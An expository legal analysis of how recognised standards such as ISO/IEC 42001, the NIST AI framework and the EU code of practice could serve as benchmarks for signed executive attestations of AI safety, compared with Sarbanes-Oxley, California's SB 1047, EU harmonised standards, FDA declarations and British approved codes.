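# Recognised standards and codes of practice as benchmarks for executive attestations of AI safety

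## What executives sign, and why the statement needs a benchmark

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that something is true. In AI governance, attestations concern the safety of an AI system or a company's safety practices. A chief technology officer might certify to a regulator that the company tested a new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. An outside auditor might certify that the company followed its own safety rules. The signature gives the signer a reason to ask hard questions before signing, and it gives a regulator or court someone to hold accountable for the statement afterwards.

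An executive's attestation works only if people can judge whether it is true, and for that they need a benchmark, a document to judge it against. Three published documents are the obvious candidates for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers how an organisation sets AI policy, assigns duties, checks itself and improves, but not how well its AI systems perform. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes accepted ways for companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

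### Following a document and being safe

"We followed document X" and "the system is safe" can look similar in a signed statement, but they are different claims. The first is about the company's conduct. It is false if the company skipped something the document requires, which an assessor can check by comparing the company's records with the text. The second is about the system, and mostly about its future. It is false if the system turns out to be dangerous, however careful the company was. A developer could meet every requirement of a standard and still release a model that helps someone cause a disaster, and a careless developer could release a harmless one.

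US securities law settled on a claim between these two, that a company's controls are effective. An officer who signs it attests that the company has procedures and that they work, but does not promise that nothing will go wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a body for US public-company auditors, explains that no practical control system can guarantee that a company's accounts will never contain a serious error, though an effective one can substantially reduce the risk. Anyone drafting an AI attestation has to choose among the same three claims, and the financial rules are the best worked-out example of how to attach a benchmark to the middle one.

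### The model from financial reporting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. FindLaw's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* reproduces the wording that took effect in August 2003. Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on my knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and its financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The officer also accepts responsibility for the company's controls and certifies having designed them, or supervised their design, to give reasonable assurance that the company's reporting is reliable. Finally, the officer confirms having told the auditors and the board's audit committee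 about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, large or small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

So one signature covers both a result (the accounts are right) and a process (the controls exist and the officers have looked at them). The phrase about knowledge turns the claim about the accounts into a claim about what the officer knew, so an officer who was honestly mistaken has not signed a falsehood.

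Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. Criminal penalties apply to a separate, shorter certification that the same two officers give under Section 906 (18 U.S.C. § 1350). An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the statute's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful false certification, the limits are $5 million and twenty years.

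Section 404, now in the U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls*, adds a yearly report in which management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, at first proposed rules that defined internal control but gave no criteria for judging whether it was effective. As the SEC (2003) recounts in its final rule, several commenters objected that management would have no measure by which to decide. Committees of the American Bar Association thought that companies could not carry out the rules effectively without such a benchmark. The SEC had asked whether it should set criteria, and everyone who answered said yes, because investors would otherwise be unable to compare companies' reports.

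The final rule therefore requires management to base its evaluation on a "suitable, recognized control framework". A body that followed due process must have established the framework, and due process includes circulating it widely for public comment. The SEC then set four tests of suitability, which it took from the audit profession's own attestation standards:

1. The framework must be free from bias. A framework that tilts towards a favourable verdict, perhaps because the companies under assessment shaped it, fails here.
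2. It must permit reasonably consistent measurement, both qualitative and quantitative. Two competent assessors who examine the same company should come out in roughly the same place.
3. It must be complete enough that it omits no factor that would change the conclusion. An AI framework with nothing on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could give a good result to a developer whose model anyone could steal.
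4. It must be relevant to the thing under evaluation, which for the SEC is control over financial reporting. A sound standard for data privacy would be a poor basis for a statement about biological weapons.

The AI examples are additions, but the tests need little adaptation, and a drafter can apply them to any document proposed as a benchmark for AI.

The SEC accepted COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* as suitable but did not make it compulsory. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a group of five accounting and auditing associations. Its framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The SEC also cited a Canadian and a British document as suitable and allowed for new ones. In its report, management must name the framework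 it used.

Management could use a good framework and still make an evasive statement, so the SEC also restricted what management may conclude. Management must state whether the controls are effective. It may not offer "negative assurance", which says only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest they are ineffective. A material weakness is roughly a flaw that leaves more than a fairly low risk of a significant error going undetected. If management finds even one, it must disclose it and may not call the controls effective. The company must keep evidence that it examined both the design of its controls and how they work in practice, and asking staff whether the controls work is generally not enough. The company's auditor attests separately, but management cannot delegate its own assessment to the auditor.

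The SEC took longer to settle exactly what the auditor should vouch for. Under the 2003 rule, the auditor gave an opinion on whether management had fairly stated its assessment. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) replaced this with an opinion directly on whether the controls are effective. Commenters split about evenly, with opponents wanting auditors to concentrate on management's own process and testing, which would be cheaper. The SEC answered that an auditor who looks only at what management has done may not learn enough to say whether management's conclusion is correct. Similarly, an auditor who checks an AI developer's paperwork against a framework but never tests the safeguards may not learn enough to say whether they work.

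The 2007 rule also gave companies a kind of safe harbour, because an evaluation that follows the SEC's own guidance satisfies the duty to evaluate. Some commenters disliked this because the guidance consisted of principles. Three of them said it lacked specific, objective criteria for showing compliance, and a group of consumer organisations expected managers to claim protection for deficient evaluations. The SEC conceded that safe harbours typically set very specific conditions, but adopted the provision anyway. Legislators who want to reward companies for following a broad AI framework can expect the same objection, which is a fair one.

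The parallel with financial reporting is incomplete because AI developers have no comparably settled standard for what makes a model safe enough. COSO's framework is a benchmark for controls, but companies also have generally accepted accounting principles, which define correct accounts. Management can call a control effective because people broadly agree on which errors it should catch.

### The AI precedent: California's SB 1047

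California nearly enacted an executive attestation requirement for AI in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

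The 5 June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the bill's strictest signature requirement. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The officer would also have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol might fail to prevent harm even if the company followed it.

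In the June text, compliance included a duty to "implement all covered guidance", which meant relevant guidance from NIST and the Division, together with industry best practices, including the precautions and tests that developers of comparable models had adopted. This would have been hard to swear to, because the bill did not list the documents, and their number would have grown whenever NIST published something relevant or a competitor adopted a new test. "All covered guidance" also does badly on the SEC's test of consistent measurement, since two careful officers could draw up quite different lists. To help, the Division was to accredit outside parties who could certify that a developer adhered to its best practices and standards, though developers would not have had to use them.

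The June text also used outside guidance to help determine which risks a developer should have foreseen. A developer could claim an exemption from many of the duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The exemption failed if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable once it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, NIST, the Division, or a standards or testing organisation that either agency cited. Using published guidance as a record of what the signer ought to have known is more manageable than using it as a list of things to implement.

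Within the month, amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 18 June, removed the duty to implement guidance, along with the exemption. The perjury clause lasted until August and drew much louder opposition. Critics claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejects that reading because perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a good-faith error about a model would not have qualified. Prosecutors also rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove. On this account, the threat served mainly to impress on the signer that the statement had to be truthful. A more reasonable worry was that an ambitious prosecutor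 might use the clause aggressively.

Wiener's August amendments to SB 1047 changed the certification to a "statement of compliance" to the state's Attorney General, with no new criminal liability, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. An officer who lied would have faced only the existing law on false documents to public agencies. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The earlier wording required a developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance against dangerous outcomes, and the bill specified that this did not mean certainty. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Brookings judged that the change would probably reduce rigour in safety but increase legal certainty,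 since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

Both houses passed the bill in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom returned it unsigned on 29 September, with the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected to which models the bill covered. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his objection that it applied stringent standards to even basic functions so long as a large system performed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his concern that targeting only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Neither objection concerns the signed statement, so the final text is still worth a drafter's attention, even though Newsom signed a different frontier AI law, SB 53, a year later.

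### What the officer would have measured against

In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the officer attests to compliance "with the requirements of this section" once a year and within 30 days of a model's first release. Some of those requirements are matters of fact that an officer can check quickly: whether the developer can shut the model down, hired an auditor, and reported safety incidents within 72 hours.

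Other requirements depend on a document that the developer writes for itself. Each developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol and carry it out as written. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. This helps somewhat with consistent measurement within one company, but not with comparison between companies. A protocol that a developer drafts alone also would not count as a recognised framework under the SEC's rule, because no independent body has put it through public comment.

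The remaining requirements called for judgement. The developer had to take reasonable care over its safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because that ban was in the same section, an officer who signed "we comply" was also signing that the model posed no unreasonable risk. This was a claim about the system itself, and the officer had less to measure it against than any other claim in the statement.

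The drafters seem to have been aware of the difficulty, because they required the officer to assess the risk that complying with the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. The statement also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact details for any third parties the officer relied on. This second requirement was added only in the final version, and it may be the most useful part of the bill for anyone drafting an attestation now, because a reader who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still judge whether the officer checked compliance.

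The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. These penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a false statement alone would not have led to one.

By then the bill had reduced NIST and industry guidance to something a developer "shall consider", along with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a California state agency and "other reputable standard-setting organizations", which could include ISO. Considering guidance doesn't require adopting it, so an officer could truthfully sign even if the company had read NIST's framework and adopted none of it. Following the guidance would also have helped a developer little in court. Courts would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care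 by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and the rigour of its work on risk. All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and none mentioned an external standard, so the nearest thing to a shared benchmark was the comparison with other developers' protocols.

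The drafters knew how to write a firmer rule. Under the presumption of conformity in European product law, a company that follows certain official standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. SB 1047 contained a similar but narrower presumption for the duty to tell employees about their rights as whistleblowers. The bill presumed that a developer had met this duty if it kept a notice posted in its workplaces and made sure that new and remote staff received one, or if it sent every employee a written notice each year and had them acknowledge it. The bill offered no such presumption for the safety of the model itself.

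## The legal effects a recognised standard can have

The presumption that SB 1047 attached to whistleblower notices is one of four effects that a legislature can give to a recognised document. The strongest is deemed compliance, under which meeting the document's requirements counts as meeting the legal duty. A presumption of conformity is weaker because someone can rebut it by proving that the company still fell short of the duty. The accused or sued company must raise an affirmative defence and support it with evidence. The weakest effect is that a court may count the company's adherence to the document as evidence of care.

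| Effect | What following the standard does for the company | How a regulator or claimant can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | The law treats the company as having met the duty | Show that the company did not meet the standard, or that the standard does not apply to the case |
| Presumption of conformity | The law assumes that the company met the duty until someone proves otherwise | Use either of the routes above, or prove that the company breached the duty all the same |
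| Affirmative defence | Nothing until the other side proves a breach; the company then escapes liability if it proves that it followed the standard and met any further conditions | Point to gaps in the company's evidence, which count against the company |
| Evidence of care | The court gives the company's conformity whatever weight it thinks right | Show that a careful company would have done more |

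This order reflects who has to prove what, which is slightly different from how much protection a company gets. A company that proves a complete affirmative defence wins even if the other side has proved a breach, whereas that proof would defeat a presumption. A developer with excellent records might therefore reasonably prefer the defence.

### One set of facts under all four rules

Suppose a law requires AI developers to take adequate measures to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A recognised standard requires developers to have biologists test each model before release, to block the kinds of request that the tests show to be dangerous, and to repeat the tests after every major update. One developer does all of this. Four months after release, the regulator discovers that users can get round the block by splitting a dangerous request across several conversations.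 The standard does not mention this trick, but other developers knew about it and had defended against it. Although nobody has been harmed, the regulator takes the developer to court.

Under deemed compliance the trick is irrelevant, because the developer did what the standard required and the law requires nothing more. The regulator loses unless it finds a requirement that the developer missed, such as a repeat test that nobody ran after the spring update. It can also press for a better standard, but that helps only with future cases.

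Under a presumption of conformity, the regulator must prove that the developer's measures were inadequate, and what other developers knew is good evidence of that. The regulator could also argue that the standard covers only requests made within a single conversation. If the court agrees, the presumption never applied to requests split across several conversations.

With an affirmative defence, the regulator must first prove that the measures were inadequate. The developer must then prove that it met all three requirements throughout. If it does, it wins despite the flaw in its safeguards. If it ran the spring tests but kept no record of them, it will probably lose. The legislature can also add conditions, such as that the developer found and fixed the problem itself. Some US state AI laws attach a defence of this general kind to the NIST framework.

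If conformity is only evidence of care, the court weighs the developer's testing against its failure to guard against a risk its competitors knew about, and the developer could easily lose. The final text of SB 1047 treated a developer's own protocol in much the same way. If a developer departed from a well-known standard, its opponent can also use that as evidence.

The missing record of the spring tests could also matter under the first two rules. A company benefits from deemed compliance or a presumption only if it met the standard, so someone has to prove that it did or didn't. A drafter should state who has to prove it, because otherwise the case may be decided on a point that the legislature never considered.

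### How a European standard acquires legal effect

European product law relies on the presumption of conformity. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The procedure has six steps:

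1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first AI request in 2023, before the AI Act became law. A 2025 request replaced it and covers the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The two bodies must report on progress every six months.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the text. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they neither vote nor draft. Interested parties can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The openness of this stage is in dispute, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is the latest intervention.
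3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. Its checklist asks whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It also asks whether the tests are reproducible and can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Both questions resemble the SEC's test of consistent measurement. When the Commission tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. It has separately judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management.
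4. **Citation.** If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then the standard has no legal effect, however good it is and however many companies follow it.
5. **Presumption.** A provider whose system meets the cited standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers.
6. **Formal objection.** A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then keeps the reference, keeps it with restrictions, or withdraws it.

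Citation in the Official Journal applies to a particular version of a standard. EUROGIP's *Decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2018) summarises *Global Garden*, a case about successive versions of one standard. The EU's General Court confirmed in that case that a standard gets its legal value from the Commission's decision to publish its reference. Anyone who signs a statement about a harmonised standard should therefore give the version and check that it is the cited one.

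AI standards reached the citation step only recently. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. A provider that meets this standard can claim the presumption for its quality management, but not for the system's accuracy or security, which are separate requirements of the Act. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is not a harmonised standard and does not carry the presumption.

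*Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) maps the legal links between the AI Act and related laws, and distinguishes a "bounded presumption of conformity" from a mere mention of one law in another. The AI Act attaches a presumption limited to cybersecurity to the EU's cybersecurity certification framework, but other product laws use that framework differently. A certificate may therefore have a different legal effect under another law, so a signer has to read the law as well as the standard to know exactly what a presumption covers.

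In its reply, the Commission describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This wording is loose, because it describes the strongest legal effect and the law provides only the second strongest. The difference matters when someone has evidence that a system conforming to the standards still breaks the law. Article 82 of the AI Act even allows authorities to demand corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

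If the standards bodies produce inadequate standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman, though it was worried about delays and was considering guidance to fill the gap. The delays are less urgent now because the Act, which the EU amended in 2026, is not expected to take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standard-setting procedure may change before then. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports Commission proposals to speed it up and give smaller companies more of a say.

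### James Elliott and the limits of the presumption

The leading case on the legal status of these standards is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction laid the floors of a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, the building became unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs before suing Irish Asphalt.

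The Irish High Court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage. Tests showed that rock from under the building failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002, particularly on sulphur content. The court held that the supplier had broken two terms that Irish law implies into a sale of goods: that the goods are of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what difference the European standard made.

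The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it and companies may prove compliance with the law by other means. The Court reasoned that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and that the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity. The Court can therefore rule on what a standard means. An officer who signs that a system conforms may later find that judges read a clause differently from the company's engineers. The judgment has also made the text of such standards easier to obtain. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

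The standard's new status did not help the supplier. The Court held that the presumption serves only to let a product circulate freely within the EU. The construction directive behind the standard dealt with market access and left contracts of sale to national law. The Irish court therefore did not have to presume that rock made to the standard was fit for its purpose. The Irish court was also not bound by the standard on how or when the builder had to prove its case, so it could accept tests that the builder ran after delivery, using methods other than those in the standard. The Supreme Court had also asked how a party could rebut the presumption, but the Court of Justice did not answer because the presumption did not apply.

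An AI developer that conforms to a cited standard should expect a similar division. A regulator would start by presuming that the developer meets the AI Act's requirements, but a customer suing over a defective system probably would not have to. This is uncertain because the Court relied on the directive's narrow aim of removing obstacles to trade, whereas the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A legislature that wants a standard to protect companies in private lawsuits should say so in the statute.

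### The declaration of conformity for medical devices

US medical device law links a recognised standard to a signed statement, which makes it the closest working model for an AI attestation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers this system under the U.S. Code's *§ 360d. Performance standards*.

The FDA recognises all or part of a standard that a national or international standards body has written. Anyone may propose a standard for recognition, and the agency must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons. A manufacturer can then either file a declaration of conformity, which certifies that its device meets the standard, or satisfy the legal requirement with other data.

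The FDA must accept a declaration of conformity to a recognised standard unless it finds that the supporting data do not demonstrate conformity or that the standard does not apply to the device. A reviewer cannot refuse a declaration merely because they think the standard is too lax, so the declaration comes close to deemed compliance with the requirement it covers. The agency can, however, withdraw its recognition of a standard for future cases.

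A recognised standard rarely covers everything a manufacturer has to show. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) warns that a device may raise safety questions that no recognised standard addresses. The agency still reviews the submission as a whole.

The guidance is also useful as a template. A declaration should identify the product, including its model number, and list each standard with its FDA recognition number and any options the manufacturer chose within it. It should give the date and place of issue and the signer's name, job and signature. It should also state any limits on its validity, such as how long it lasts and what the manufacturer tested. A manufacturer that has deviated from the standard may still cite it in the submission but may not declare conformity to it. A manufacturer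 also may not use a declaration to promise future conformity, so it has to finish the work before it signs.

How much evidence the FDA wants with the declaration depends on the kind of standard:

- If the standard contains both a test and a single set of pass marks, the agency generally does not ask for the data.
- If it describes a test without a pass mark, the manufacturer should submit its results and explain how it judged them.
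- If it lets the manufacturer choose what to test or how, the manufacturer should explain those choices.
- If it contains neither tests nor pass marks, the agency expects a complete test report.

This extra evidence is often needed when a standard covers a process, and the FDA gives ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, as an example. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework also mainly cover process, so a regulator that copied the FDA's approach for AI would ask for the evaluation results along with the signature.

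The FDA can demand the underlying data at any time. The manufacturer must keep the data for two years after the agency classifies or approves the device, or for the device's expected design life, whichever is longer. An AI law would need a different period, because developers do not give models a design life and may replace them within months.

A manufacturer that declares conformity to a recognised standard also becomes legally bound by every clause of it. Under section 351(e)(2) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a device declared to conform is "adulterated" unless it is "in all respects in conformity" with the standard, and selling an adulterated device across state lines is illegal. The standard remains voluntary for a manufacturer that makes no declaration, which can ignore a minor clause if it proves its case with other data.

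Section 331 of the U.S. Code prohibits falsifying a declaration or refusing to hand over the data behind it. It also prohibits submitting a required report on a device that is false or misleading in any material respect. The FDA reads the second prohibition as covering unintentional falsehoods as well as deliberate ones.

Violating section 331 is a crime, punishable under section 333 by up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to three years if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. Officers can be liable for the lesser offence even if they did not know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. Officers can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.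 This rule is much stricter than that of Sarbanes-Oxley, whose criminal penalties require knowledge. A legislature that borrows the FDA's declaration for AI should decide deliberately whether to borrow this rule too.

### British approved codes of practice

British workplace safety law makes it risky to depart from a code more than it rewards companies for following one. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can approve a code of practice as practical guidance on particular legal duties. It must consult other government bodies, get a minister's consent, and issue a notice naming the legal provisions the code supports.

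The regulator can approve all or part of a code that someone else wrote, and later revisions count only once it has approved them. An AI regulator with the same power could approve only the few chapters of an international standard that contain checkable requirements. This would also avoid the open-endedness of SB 1047's "all covered guidance".

Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code is not an offence and does not by itself make a company liable in a civil case. But if prosecutors charge the company with breaching a duty that the code supports, they can put the relevant part of the code in evidence. If they prove that the company did not follow that part, the court must treat the matter to which it relates as proved, unless the company satisfies the court that it met the duty in some other way.

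In the biological weapons example, suppose the standard is an approved code and the developer skipped the repeat tests after its spring update. Prosecutors would need to prove only the omission. The court would then accept that the developer had not tested adequately, unless the developer showed that it had met the legal duty another way, perhaps by continuously monitoring the model in use. If the developer had run every test and missed only the trick with split requests, section 17 would not help either side. It contains no presumption in favour of a company that follows the code, so the developer's conformity would be ordinary evidence.

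This approach suits AI in one respect, since a developer can use a better method than the code's if it can justify the choice later. It works only if the code is specific, because prosecutors can prove that a company did not run a test but would struggle to prove that it did not "consider" a risk. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a jury instruction may not shift the burden of proof on an element of a crime to the defendant, so a US version would probably have to be confined to civil enforcement.

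### Whether the company complied and whether the officer told the truth

All of these rules determine what happens to the company. Whether the officer's statement was true and whether the officer believed it are separate questions, and the answers can differ in several ways.

Suppose nobody ran the spring tests, but staff told the officer they had, and the officer signed a statement that the company conforms to the standard. The officer believed the statement, but it is false, and the company has lost whatever protection the standard offered. The officer's legal position depends on the wording of the statement and of the law. A Sarbanes-Oxley-style certificate, worded "based on my knowledge", would still be truthful. Under the device rules, the product would be adulterated whatever the officer believed, and the FDA would regard even an honest mistake in the declaration as prohibited.

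Suppose the officer knew that nobody had run the tests, but also knew that the company's monitoring did the same job better. The company may well have complied with the law, since British codes, European harmonised standards and FDA-recognised standards all allow other methods. But an officer who signs that the company conforms to the standard has still lied. A truthful attestation would have disclosed the departure and explained the alternative.

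An officer might also sign without checking anything, and the company might turn out to have complied. A law that punishes only false statements does not cover this officer, because the statement is true. To cover this case, the law has to require the officer to attest to having checked, as Sarbanes-Oxley does and SB 1047 would have done.

The legal effect of the standard also changes what an officer can safely sign. Whether "We conform to the standard" is true depends on the same evidence under every rule, but whether "We comply with the law" is true also depends on the rule. If conformity is deemed to be compliance, the second statement follows from the first. If conformity creates a presumption of compliance, the officer in the original example, whose company ran every test but missed the trick with split requests, would have had good reason to sign the second statement. It would still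 turn out to be false once the regulator proved that the safeguards were inadequate. If conformity is an affirmative defence, the company can win its case and the officer's statement that it complied with the law can still be false, because the defence excuses a breach that the regulator has proved. If conformity is only evidence of care, an officer who signs the second statement is predicting what a court would decide.

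## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest of the three candidate benchmarks to cite in a statement of conformity, because outside firms already audit companies against it and issue certificates. An officer can attach the certificate to the statement, and a regulator can check it with the issuer. But the certificate covers only the company's AI management system, not the performance of its models, and only the parts of the business that the company put forward for audit.

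### What the standard requires

Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services can apply the standard, whatever its size. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same titles as the clauses in ISO's standards on quality and information security. In outline, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) requires the following:

- Clause 4 (context): the organisation identifies its role, the intended purpose of its AI systems, and the people and bodies with an interest in them. It decides which of their requirements it will address, and sets the boundaries of its management system.
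- Clause 5 (leadership): top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides resources. The policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.
- Clause 6 (planning): the organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, plans how to assess and treat risks, and sets objectives.
- Clause 7 (support): it makes sure that staff are competent and that documents are under control.
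- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out the assessments and treatments that it planned under clause 6.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): it monitors results, audits itself, and has top management review the system.
- Clause 10 (improvement): when it finds that it has not met a requirement, it corrects the failure and deals with the cause.

Clause 6 matters most for a statement about safety. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, and its staff realise that criminals could use it to write malicious software. The company must already have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It estimates how likely the misuse is and how bad the consequences would be, and compares the result with those criteria. If the risk is too high, it chooses controls (measures that change a risk), such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. Management must then approve the plan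 for these controls and accept the remaining risk.

The company must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the effects of AI on individuals, groups and societies. The risk assessment starts from the company's own objectives, so alone it might treat malicious software mainly as a threat to the company's reputation. The impact assessment requires the company to consider the effects on others too, such as a hospital whose records the software locks up.

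Neither assessment sets a limit on acceptable risk. The company chooses its own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately avoids specific guidance on how to run processes such as risk management, and expects organisations to combine other frameworks and standards with their own experience.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists controls for the organisation to consider, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An anonymous online index, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, gives the same numbers and lists the nine areas. The table adds an example of what each area's controls cover.

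| Area of Annex A | Example of what the controls deal with |
|---|---|
| Policies | Writing an AI policy and reviewing it |
| Internal organisation | Giving staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | Recording the data, tools, computing power and people that a system depends on |
| Impact assessment | Documenting effects on individuals and on society |
| Life cycle | Testing a system, releasing it and monitoring it in operation |
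| Data | Checking the quality and origin of data |
| Information for interested parties | Telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | Keeping to a system's intended use |
| Third parties | Dividing responsibilities among the company, its suppliers and its customers |

These controls are broad. The testing control, for example, requires the organisation to define and document its own measures for verifying and validating a system, and to specify when it will use them. A company could satisfy this control by trying fifty malicious requests on its coding assistant or by hiring professional hackers to attack the assistant for a month.

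An organisation does not have to adopt every control in the annex, and it can add others. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the controls that address it.

The statement of applicability is more informative than the certificate for anyone checking an attestation. It should show whether the company identified malicious software as a risk and, if so, what it did about it. The standard does not require the company to publish the statement, so a regulator or auditor will usually have to ask for it. An officer should read it before signing anything that relies on the certificate.

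### How a company gets certified

The company chooses the scope of its management system, which can cover the whole business, one division or a single product. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and to document the scope, but sets no minimum. A company could therefore leave its riskiest work outside the scope and still get a certificate.

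The company then hires a certifier, since ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone against them. IEC (2025) classes certification as third-party conformity assessment, which means that the assessor is independent of the company and its customers. A certifier may itself be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has confirmed it is competent to do this work. Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, so anyone checking a certificate should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

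ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. For the coding assistant, they would look for a written procedure for assessing misuse. In stage 2, they examine records, interview staff and observe work to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They might ask for the misuse assessment staff did before the latest release, and for evidence that the company installed the filter it had chosen. They work from samples, so they may never look at a particular model or decision. The company must correct any major failure before the certifier issues a certificate.

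A certificate normally lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits that are narrower than the first audit and check that the management system is still working. The company needs a fuller audit to renew the certificate before it expires. An AI developer could release several models between audits. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw the certificate before it expires, so an officer should confirm its status on the day of signing.

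In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems. It is meant to help those firms demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. The British standards body's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025) links its specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff to the newness of this certification market. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as a criterion when they assess certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025, introductory material).

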